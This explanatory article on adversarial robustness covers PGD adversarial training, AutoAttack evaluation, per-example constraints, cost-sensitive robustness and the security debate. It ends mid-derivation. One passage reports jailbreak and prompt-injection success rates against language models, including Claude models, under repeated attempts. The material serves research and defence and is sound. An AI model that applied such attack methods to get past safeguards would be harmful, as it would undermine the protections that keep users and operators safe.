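# Adversarial robustness as a constraint on every example or as an expected loss, and the cost in standard accuracy

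## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and three levels of worst case

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the animal in the picture. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes these weights on labelled examples. The resulting networks are very accurate on ordinary test images, but they can be wrong almost every time on images that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice.

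Researchers define robustness to these changes in two main ways. One measures the damage from the worst allowed change to each example and averages it over examples, giving a number that training can reduce. The other requires that no allowed change to any example be harmful, and this requirement either holds or fails. Both use the same few definitions.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

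Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily, and that images built to fool one network were often hard for others, including networks trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a network correctly labels one picture "Panda" but gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

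To make this precise, write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the classifier and $\delta$ for the perturbation, meaning the change that the attacker adds to $x$. The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains every change the attacker may make, usually all those of size at most some budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$, with $\delta$ in $\Delta$, for which $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, so an $\ell_2$ budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

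The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. This means the attacker may change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) uses budgets like this one because they are small enough that the true label should stay the same. But even this budget allows up to 17 settings for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, which gives as many as $17^{3072}$ versions of one photograph, too many to try them all.

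The budget is one part of a threat model, the statement of what a defence should withstand. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label; in malware detection, only the error that lets a malicious program pass as benign may matter. The perturbation set limits the attacker's capabilities. Some limit is necessary, since an attacker without one could replace the whole image or tamper with the weights. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries or learn a few facts about it. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, on the old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. From here on, the attacker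 has white-box access, wants any wrong label and must stay within a norm budget.

That is a narrow picture of an attacker, and Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly. They defend the practice by arguing that a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Robustness within the budget does not imply robustness to realistic attacks.

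### Zero-one loss, surrogate loss and expected adversarial loss

A loss is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. The zero-one loss is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over unmodified test inputs is the error rate, and one minus the error rate is the standard accuracy.

Training cannot easily minimise zero-one loss, because a tiny adjustment to the weights usually changes no label at all, and the loss then gives no hint of which way to go. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to be small when the labels are right. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If $p_y$ is 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and if $p_y$ is 0.1 it is about 2.3. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over examples drawn from the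 data distribution, ordinary training aims to minimise the standard risk:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker move first. The adversarial loss on one example is the largest loss anywhere in its perturbation set, and averaging it over examples gives the expected adversarial loss:

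$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

If zero-one loss replaces cross-entropy inside the brackets, the maximum is 1 when any allowed perturbation produces a wrong label and 0 otherwise. One minus the average of this maximum over the test set is the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Making no change is always allowed, so an input that the classifier gets wrong unperturbed counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy.

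### Adversarial training

Minimising the expected adversarial loss means solving two nested problems. The inner problem is to find a perturbation that gives a high loss for the current weights, and the outer one is to improve the weights against it. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed an early approach to the inner problem that needs little compute, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full budget, in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with several small ones. Their procedure, known as adversarial training, goes as follows.

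1. Take a batch of training images and start each from a random point inside its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed, and move each pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result has left the perturbation set, project it back to the nearest allowed point. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
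4. Now hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower the loss on those images. Go on to the next batch.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. This is projected gradient ascent, since it climbs the loss. The literature calls it PGD, for projected gradient *descent*, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale.

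Two parts of the procedure lack a proof for real networks. The first is the inner search, which may miss the highest loss because the loss has many local peaks within the perturbation set. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients would rarely find anything much worse, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks could exist. The second is the weight update in step 4, which relies on Danskin's theorem. For smooth functions, the theorem shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere and the search finds only approximate maxima, so the support for this step is also experimental, namely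 that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

In their experiments, a wide network with ordinary training had 95.2% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% accuracy under a PGD attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD to 45.8% and, as it usually does, lowered standard accuracy, here to 87.3%. The gain in robustness depended on the quality of the inner search. When they trained the same network against the one-step method instead, it scored 95.1% against that method and 0.0% against PGD.

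### Measuring robust accuracy

Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly for norm budgets is NP-hard (roughly, no known method is fast in every case), even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the classifier still gets right. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that input, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Certificates, which are proofs that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction on a given input, give a lower bound.

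A search for adversarial examples can fail because of numerical rounding. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a network so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. The gradient then gives PGD no direction to move in, and the network looks robust. Rescaling the network's outputs makes the attack work again without changing any of the network's decisions.

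Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks with fixed settings and measures robust accuracy as the share of test inputs on which none of them succeeds. When Croce and Hein used it to re-test 49 published models, 13 scored more than ten percentage points below the original claim, and Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports this robust accuracy next to standard accuracy for published image classifiers at fixed budgets. Each robust accuracy applies only to one budget and one norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the de facto standard but criticizes evaluation at a single fixed $\varepsilon$ as brittle.

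### Three levels

An error on a perturbed input depends on both the example and the perturbation. One can average over each or take its worst case, and three of the combinations matter here.

The mildest averages over both. With $r$ for a stated distribution of perturbations, such as uniform noise over $\Delta$, and $\ell$ for whichever loss is in use, the quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

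The middle level takes the worst perturbation for each example and then averages over examples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The strictest has no average in it. It is the per-example constraint:

$$f(x+\delta)=y \quad\text{for every } \delta\in\Delta \text{ and every example } (x,y).$$

A constraint on "every example" needs to specify whether it covers every image in a finite training or test set, or every input the classifier might ever receive, which is a far stronger requirement.

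Robust accuracy belongs to the middle level because it is worst-case over perturbations but an average over inputs. The usual vocabulary makes the average easy to miss. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, call the middle-level loss the "worst-case loss", although their formula begins with an expectation over examples. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) rewrites the inner maximum in a way that shows where the average enters. For a single example, the adversarial loss is the smallest number $t$ such that $\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\le t$ for all $\delta$ in $\Delta$. Each example has its own $t$, and training lowers only the mean of these numbers. A few examples can therefore keep a very large $t$ if enough others have a small one, whereas the per-example constraint sets the same bound for every example.

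The three levels differ in a made-up example with 100 inputs and 1,000 allowed perturbations of each, or 100,000 pairs in all. The classifier labels 90 of the inputs correctly under every perturbation. For each of the other 10, exactly one perturbation produces a wrong label. Only 10 pairs are wrong, so accuracy on random perturbations is 99.99%. An attacker who searches thoroughly will find all 10, so robust accuracy is 90%. The per-example constraint fails, and would fail even if only one pair were wrong.

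Moving the harmful perturbations around shows what each figure responds to:

| Harmful perturbations | Accuracy on random perturbations | Robust accuracy | Per-example constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each of 10 inputs | 99.99% | 90% | Fails |
| Ten for a single input | 99.99% | 99% | Fails |
| All 1,000 for each of 10 inputs | 90% | 90% | Fails |

Accuracy on random perturbations depends on the total number of harmful pairs, regardless of how they are distributed across inputs, whereas robust accuracy depends on how many inputs have at least one. An input that fails under a single rare perturbation therefore lowers robust accuracy as much as one that fails under every perturbation. Probabilistic robustness requires correct classification under most perturbations drawn from a stated distribution, and it falls between the first two levels. If "most" means 99%, all 100 inputs in the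 original case pass.

Testing one random perturbation per input would probably miss the problem, since it has only about a 1% chance of finding any error. Testing a hundred per input would expose, on average, about one of the ten vulnerable inputs. Carlini and colleagues make the same point with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

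The same gap is wider in real classifiers. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Robey and colleagues measured 94.38% accuracy on unmodified images, 91.31% averaged over 100 random perturbations per image, and 1.25% under a PGD attack with the same budget. Almost every image had a harmful perturbation nearby, but random sampling seldom found it. For an adversarially trained network, the three figures were 84.38%, 84.15% and 47.07%. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a starker contrast in another network with ordinary training. On average, 97.64% of its correct predictions on unmodified images stayed correct under random noise, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%.

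On a finite test set, the per-example constraint requires a robust accuracy of exactly 100%. No published CIFAR-10 classifier comes close at the usual perturbation budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes 98 classifiers from RobustBench for that setting, and the most robust scores 75.28%. On about a quarter of the test images, it is wrong either before or after an attack.

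## The security case for requiring robustness on every example

An average describes a classifier well when inputs arrive at random. But someone who wants to get a prohibited picture past a photo filter can choose the picture, learn how the filter works and try again when an attempt fails. A robust accuracy of 75% leaves that person a quarter of the pictures to choose from. On the security view, a classifier is therefore secure only if no such picture exists, which is the per-example constraint.

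### An attacker who chooses the input

Carlini and colleagues call adversarial robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is effective only if no attack can bypass it. Testing a classifier on images of cats can show that it recognises cats, but a list of failed attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the next attack may work, as has often happened in this field. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary and to design attacks for the particular defence under test. Off-the-shelf attacks are a poor substitute, because their designers tuned them against older defences.

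The assumption that the attacker knows the system is called Kerckhoffs' principle, and it dates from nineteenth-century cryptography. It still allows the defender a small secret, such as a key. For such a secret to be legitimate, Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The list of images that a network gets wrong meets neither condition, because an attacker can discover entries by querying and the defender cannot change the list without retraining. Even after retraining, images that fooled the old network often fool the new one.

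The same reasoning affects how to report an evaluation. Suppose two attacks each break 30 of 100 images, with 20 in common. Robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone, but an attacker can use whichever one works on the image at hand, and together they break 40. Write $c(a,x)=1$ if the classifier still labels $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the left-hand side of

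$$\operatorname{mean}_{x}\,\min_{a}\,c(a,x)\;\le\;\min_{a}\,\operatorname{mean}_{x}\,c(a,x),$$

which is 60% here, although they note that in practice the two sides are often close. They call this per-example reporting. It is still weaker than the per-example constraint, because it lets the attacker choose the attack for each image but still averages over the images.

Part of the argument applies even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. It would almost always pass a million random tests, but in wide use it may soon receive a billion inputs. They argue that if a powerful adversary searches for failures and finds none, that is strong evidence that unforeseen chance events will not cause one either.

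### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the attacker's chance of at least one success is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. It reaches 50% after 693 attempts and 99% after about 4,600. To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts to 1%, the defender must hold the attacker's success rate per attempt to about one in 100,000. A system that accepts automated queries is therefore poorly protected even at a failure rate that would look excellent in a benchmark.

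The calculation depends on the attempts being independent, and often they aren't. Most image classifiers give the same answer to the same input every time, so a retry has to change something. More importantly, some targets are easier than others. Suppose the 0.1% average arises because one image in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who must use one particular image then has a 0.1% chance of success, no matter how many retries they make. An attacker who can draw a fresh image each time reaches 63% after 1,000 draws. One who already knows which image works needs a single attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction between the first two cases for language models, with one formula for repeated attacks on one request and another for attacks on a new random request each time.

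Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined data on repeated attempts to make language models comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across prompts usually rose much more slowly, because a few prompts had a tiny chance of success per attempt and kept failing over a very large number of attempts. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, was the exception, as every prompt eventually worked on it and its average rose faster.

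Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, show a similar slowdown. The security firm Gray Swan measured a 4.7% success rate for a single strong attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Retrying helped the attacker a great deal, but less than it would have if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, which would have given about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

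Attempts may also not be independent, since an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than one who guesses afresh each time. The defender may, however, limit the number of attempts. Gilmer and colleagues mention a social media site that bans a user after the first prohibited upload.

Later models resist these attacks better, but a finite run of failed attacks does not rule out a successful one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on a later Anthropic model in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were random draws, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers do not choose their attacks at random, so their success rate could be higher. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed injection attempts provide "no guarantees"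 against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

### When the attacker favours weak examples

Robust accuracy gives every test image the same weight. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, a paper from the 2021 AAAI conference, measured what happens when the attacker does not. They first attack every test image in the usual way. For each attacked image they compute a margin $m$, the probability that the network gives the correct label minus the highest probability it gives any wrong one. A negative margin means that the attack has worked. The attacker then samples images with probability proportional to

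$$e^{-\alpha m}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$, all images are equally likely. At $\alpha = 2$, an image with a margin of −0.5 is about seven times as likely as one with a margin of +0.5.

Zeng and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10 networks trained with either Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training or TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances standard accuracy against robustness. They also trained networks with a version of TRADES that puts more weight on vulnerable examples. The table gives accuracy under attack.

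| Training method | All images equally likely | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.29% | 25.09% | 17.33% | 11.66% |
| TRADES | 53.38% | 33.36% | 25.92% | 19.78% |
| TRADES, reweighted | 54.10% | 36.36% | 29.52% | 23.62% |

Accuracy drops from 53.38% to 19.78% only because the sampling now favours images on which the attacker has already succeeded. The network and the perturbations are the same, and the attack breaks the same 46.62% of images. If the attacker also uses the weights when crafting the perturbations, accuracy falls a little further, to 17.14%.

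The 19.78% figure depends on $\alpha$, which the data do not determine, so it should not replace 53.38% as the network's true robustness. As $\alpha$ grows, the sampling concentrates on the image with the lowest margin, and if even one image has a negative margin, the weighted accuracy tends to zero. Only a classifier that withstands attack on every image scores the same for every $\alpha$, so a robust accuracy below 100% gives no protection against an attacker who can choose freely among the test images.

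Few attackers have that freedom. A spammer may not care which advertisement gets through, but someone trying to post a particular photograph can't switch to another. If the photograph is typical, the unweighted 53.38% is the better guide to their chances. The reweighted training modestly improves the defence against the freer attacker, from 19.78% to 23.62%, without lowering ordinary robust accuracy.

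### Mislabelled training images as an audit

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, try to expose weak examples by planting them. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors insert special records, called canaries, into the training data and test the trained model on them.

To build the canaries, Jung and Szyller first train a reference network on the original CIFAR-10 data. For each training image that it labels correctly, they find the runner-up, meaning the wrong label with the highest score, and the gap $m(x)$ between the score of the correct label and that of the runner-up. They then estimate how small an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ could make this gap:

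$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1.$$

The second term is the most the gap could shrink if it changed linearly with the pixels. The 500 images with the lowest $s$, 1% of the training set, become canaries. Their pixels stay the same, but the runner-up label replaces the correct one. A new network is then adversarially trained on the altered data.

The test first checks which canaries the new network has learned, meaning which ones it gives the false label. In the main experiment, it had learned 337 of them (67.40%). The test then runs a PGD attack on those 337 images, with the usual budget of 8/255, to push each one back towards its original, correct label. This succeeded for 91.10% of them. An ordinary attack on the same network changed only 36.82% of correctly classified test images to a wrong label. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation largely misses the failures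 that canaries expose.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two percentages measure opposite changes. The 36.82% refers to correct answers that an attacker made wrong, and the 91.10% to wrong answers that a perturbation made right. A canary of a cat with the label "dog" still looks like a cat, and the network has learned from thousands of correctly labelled cats, so a small perturbation should often be enough to make it answer "cat". An attacker gains nothing from correcting the network's answer, and the result does not show that an attacker could change the answers for 91% of any group of correctly classified images.

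Jung and Szyller's own control experiment supports this reading. They matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and a similar value of $s$, and left its label unchanged. The network gave 23.80% of these images the runner-up label without any attack. Of those, 99.16% returned to the correct label under the same procedure, and they needed smaller perturbations than the canaries did. Misclassified images near a decision boundary therefore recover at high rates even without a planted false label. Even canaries picked at random recovered 80% to 85% of the time, although the network had learned few of them.

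Recovery also depends on how firmly the network has learned the false label. In another experiment, the recovery rate fell from 65.88% for canaries left out of training to 35.88% for canaries repeated ten times. This complicates comparisons between defences. With 1% canaries, TRADES had a recovery rate of only 64.29%, but it had learned 98% of the false labels, while adversarial training had learned 67.40%.

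The network misclassified 23.80% of the unaltered control images without any perturbation, which may be the most relevant figure for ordinary inputs. A reference network had labelled all of these images correctly, and the selection rule had marked them as fragile. The rate is only slightly above the network's 18.84% error rate on unseen test images, although networks usually do better on their training images than on new ones. The audit offers some support for the claim that weak examples are predictable, but it does not measure how weak the worst ordinary examples are.

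### What one counterexample can refute

Jung and Szyller are more convincing when they distinguish two kinds of robustness claim. A robust accuracy of 51.31%, the figure for their network with canaries, means that 48.69% of test images fail, so one more adversarial example does not contradict it. In a test set of 10,000 images, breaking one more image lowers the figure by 0.01 percentage points. To refute the claim, a critic needs a better attack that works on many images, as AutoAttack did with the 13 models that lost more than ten percentage points.

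A certificate makes a claim about one input, covering every perturbation up to some size $r$, the certified radius:

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le r.$$

A certificate is a claim that no perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $r$ changes the label, so a single counterexample refutes it. Some certificates hold only with high probability. A counterexample to one of these still refutes the certificate for that input, but it may be one of the rare errors that the method permits, and only a pattern of such errors would count against the method.

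Jung and Szyller attacked canaries inside the certified regions of two kinds of certified classifier and found no counterexamples, but the regions were small. Under randomized smoothing, which certifies the majority vote of a network over many noisy copies of an image, the average certified $\ell_2$ radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for regular images. With the other method, about 4.6% of the canaries had a certified radius of zero, so their certificates covered no perturbed inputs and no attack could refute them.

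### Whether attackers use small perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues take security seriously, but they doubt that the usual robustness research improves it. They agree with supporters of the per-example constraint that the standard robustness figure is only an average. But their main objection is to the perturbation set itself, so it would apply even to a model with a perfect score on every example.

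Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they can submit. The most restricted attacker receives a random image and may make only changes that no human could detect, while the least restricted may submit anything. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers needed undetectable changes and found no compelling example. Pirates who stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the lower quality. Spammers design images from scratch. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any lighting.

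A norm-bounded defence may offer little against such people. In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' classifier for the MNIST handwritten digits, which at the time no one had broken within its $\ell_\infty$ budget. When the attacker could alter the background freely but had to leave the digit readable, accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attacker, who drew random lines across the image and knew nothing about the network, needed a median of six queries to find an error.

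Gilmer and colleagues also argue that training for robustness can make a system less secure. In their "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified images until the model makes a mistake. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. At those rates, an attacker who submits random test images would need about 21 attempts on average to find an error in the ordinary network and about 8 in the robust one. Gilmer and colleagues say a higher test error should count as a loss of security unless the defender has good reason to think that attackers will stay within small perturbations.

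One of the paper's own authors, Ian Goodfellow, dissents in a separate subsection. He argues that the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find and repeat them easily, and that a defender should estimate how often attackers will be present. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from an attacker, accuracy in use is

$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{standard}} + q\,A_{\text{robust}}.$$

With the accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured for their two networks, the robust one has the higher expected accuracy once $q$ exceeds about 16%. Comparing expected accuracy is a sensible way to choose between imperfect classifiers, but it treats all errors as equally serious and goes back to averaging, which someone who fears a single disastrous failure would reject.

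Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues replied the following year that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. The argument holds when a realistic attacker can make any small change. Someone who uploads an image file can usually set each pixel at will, so a classifier that fails on small pixel changes is not safe from that person. It is weaker for malware, where a small change to the features a detector reads may not correspond to any working program, and for physical objects, where a camera may blur away a fine pattern.

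A guarantee for every example under one norm can still leave a model quite vulnerable to attacks under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several norms. Taking the worst result across norms lowered measured robustness by an average of 23.5 percentage points compared with the $\ell_\infty$ test alone.

The reply also doesn't answer the point about test error. On a strict reading, the per-example constraint does answer it, because the perturbation set includes making no change, so a classifier that satisfies the constraint on every input has no ordinary errors for the test set attack to exploit. But the constraint then requires a perfect classifier. Carlini and colleagues accept elsewhere in their paper that if attacks are very unlikely and their consequences mild, any loss of standard accuracy may be unacceptable.

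### Ruling out only the harmful errors

A defender can ask for less by listing the errors that would do harm. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, start from cases such as malware detection, where one kind of error does far more harm than the other. They record such differences in a cost matrix, with one entry for each pair of true label and wrong label. If $\Omega_y$ is the set of wrong labels that would be harmful for an input of class $y$, the per-example constraint becomes

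$$f(x+\delta)\notin\Omega_y\quad\text{for every }\delta\in\Delta.$$

The attacker can still choose any perturbation in the set, and the model must still be robust on every example of the classes that matter. But if the only harmful mistake is classifying a frog as a bird, a perturbation that makes the model classify a frog as a deer is now acceptable.

Zhang and Evans train with the ordinary loss on unmodified images plus a penalty for harmful changes that they cannot rule out, using a method that bounds the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set. Their error measure is the share of relevant test images without a certificate, so it may include images that no attack could actually break. The comparison is with a network trained to resist every kind of error. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, for a budget of 2/255:

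| Errors to rule out | Uncertified, general training | Uncertified, cost-sensitive training | Standard accuracy, general training | Standard accuracy, cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog labelled as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 68.20% | 72.12% |
| Cat labelled as plane | 9.30% | 2.60% | 68.20% | 71.37% |
| Dog labelled as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% | 68.20% | 69.31% |

The gains tend to be larger when fewer errors are listed as harmful. Standard accuracy also rose, which suggests that a narrower constraint reduces it less. Part of the rise, however, may come from the separate term for unmodified images, which the general method lacked.

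Costs can also vary by degree. For a forger who changes digits on a cheque, Zhang and Evans set the cost of turning a smaller digit into a larger one at the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 9 has a cost of 64 and reading it as a 2 has a cost of 1. On MNIST, cost-sensitive training lowered the average cost per image from 2.245 to 0.947. With graded costs the target is an average again, so a model can have a low average cost and still make a few high-cost errors.

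The yes-or-no version preserves the security argument without requiring a perfect classifier. These experiments still did not meet it, even at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. Of the 1,000 frog images in the test set, 12 had no certificate against being classified as birds.

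## Robustness written and trained as an explicit constraint

Zhang and Evans discouraged harmful errors by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. A penalty doesn't limit these errors, so a model can still make a few if doing so lowers the rest of the loss enough. A constraint sets a limit first, and training then searches for a good classifier within it. The limit can apply to the adversarial loss of each example or only to the average, in which case individual examples may still fail.

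### Four training problems

For training example $i$ of $n$, let $s_i$ be the standard loss (the loss on the unmodified input) and let $a_i$ be the adversarial loss. Both depend on the network's weights. The developer chooses the caps $c$ and $\rho$ before training.

| Problem | Minimise | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| Pure feasibility | Nothing | $a_i \le c$ for every $i$ |
| Per-example constraints | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | $a_i \le c$ for every $i$ |
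| Adversarial cap | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i \le c$ |
| Standard cap | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i \le \rho$ |

Only pure feasibility and per-example constraints protect every example, and they accept exactly the same classifiers. Pure feasibility allows any of them, while the per-example problem selects the one with the lowest average standard loss. With a suitable $c$, this choice doesn't change accuracy on the unmodified training images, because making no change is an allowed perturbation and so every acceptable classifier labels them all correctly. Minimising the standard loss can then only raise the classifier's confidence in those labels, which may or may not help on new images.

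*Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) caps the average adversarial loss and makes the standard loss as low as that cap allows. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) instead caps the standard loss, which is measured on unmodified inputs, and makes the model as robust as that cap allows. Some of the same researchers later wrote *Probabilistically Robust Learning*.

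The two problems are similar, because developers usually solve either one by training on a weighted sum of the two averages. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so a weight of 5 on the adversarial loss and 1 on the standard loss gives the same best classifier as weights of 1 and 0.2. In practice, the problems differ in which average the developer fixes in advance.

For cross-entropy, any cap below $\ln 2$ (about 0.693) guarantees a correct prediction. The loss is $-\log p_y$, so a loss below $\ln 2$ means that the correct label has a probability above one half, which is more than all the other labels combined. If $a_i$ is below $\ln 2$, the prediction is therefore correct under every allowed perturbation.

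A cross-entropy loss below $\ln 2$ guarantees a correct classification, but with more than two classes, a correct classification can have a higher loss. For example, a network that assigns 20% probability to the correct label and about 9% to each of nine wrong labels classifies the example correctly with a loss of 1.61. A cap of $\ln 2$ is therefore stricter than necessary for correct classification. The guarantee also holds only if the cap applies to the true maximum loss over the allowed perturbations, which an attack may not find.

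### Separate bounds and a common bound

Minimising the expected adversarial loss gives each example its own bound $t$ and lowers only the average of the bounds. Robey and colleagues write the whole problem in what mathematicians call the epigraph form, after the region on or above the graph of a function:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[t(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\le t(x,y)\;\text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\text{ and almost every }(x,y).$$

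"Almost every" allows exceptions that together have zero probability. Adversarial training thus already involves a constraint for every perturbation of every example. But the constraints rule nothing out, because each bound can rise as far as its example requires. The hard version replaces all the bounds with one fixed number:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\le c\quad\text{for every }\delta\in\Delta\text{ and every example }(x,y).$$

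Suppose there are two classes and four images. One classifier has an adversarial loss of 0.6 on each image, for an average of 0.6. Another has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, for an average of 0.5. Minimising the expected adversarial loss favours the second classifier, although under the worst perturbation it gives the fourth image's correct label a probability of only 18%. Only the first classifier satisfies a cap of 0.65 on every example. Both satisfy the same cap on the average, so in the adversarial-cap problem the choice between them would depend on standard loss alone.

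### The exact constraint for a linear classifier

For a neural network, checking the hard constraint means searching a huge perturbation set. For a linear classifier, a short calculation replaces the search. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score $w\cdot x+b$. The prediction is correct when the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive. A perturbation changes the margin to

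$$y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)+\sum_j y\,w_j\delta_j .$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker can choose each $\delta_j$ separately, anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The lowest possible value of $y\,w_j\delta_j$ is $-\varepsilon|w_j|$, which the attacker reaches by setting $\delta_j=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$. Adding up the terms gives the worst-case margin:

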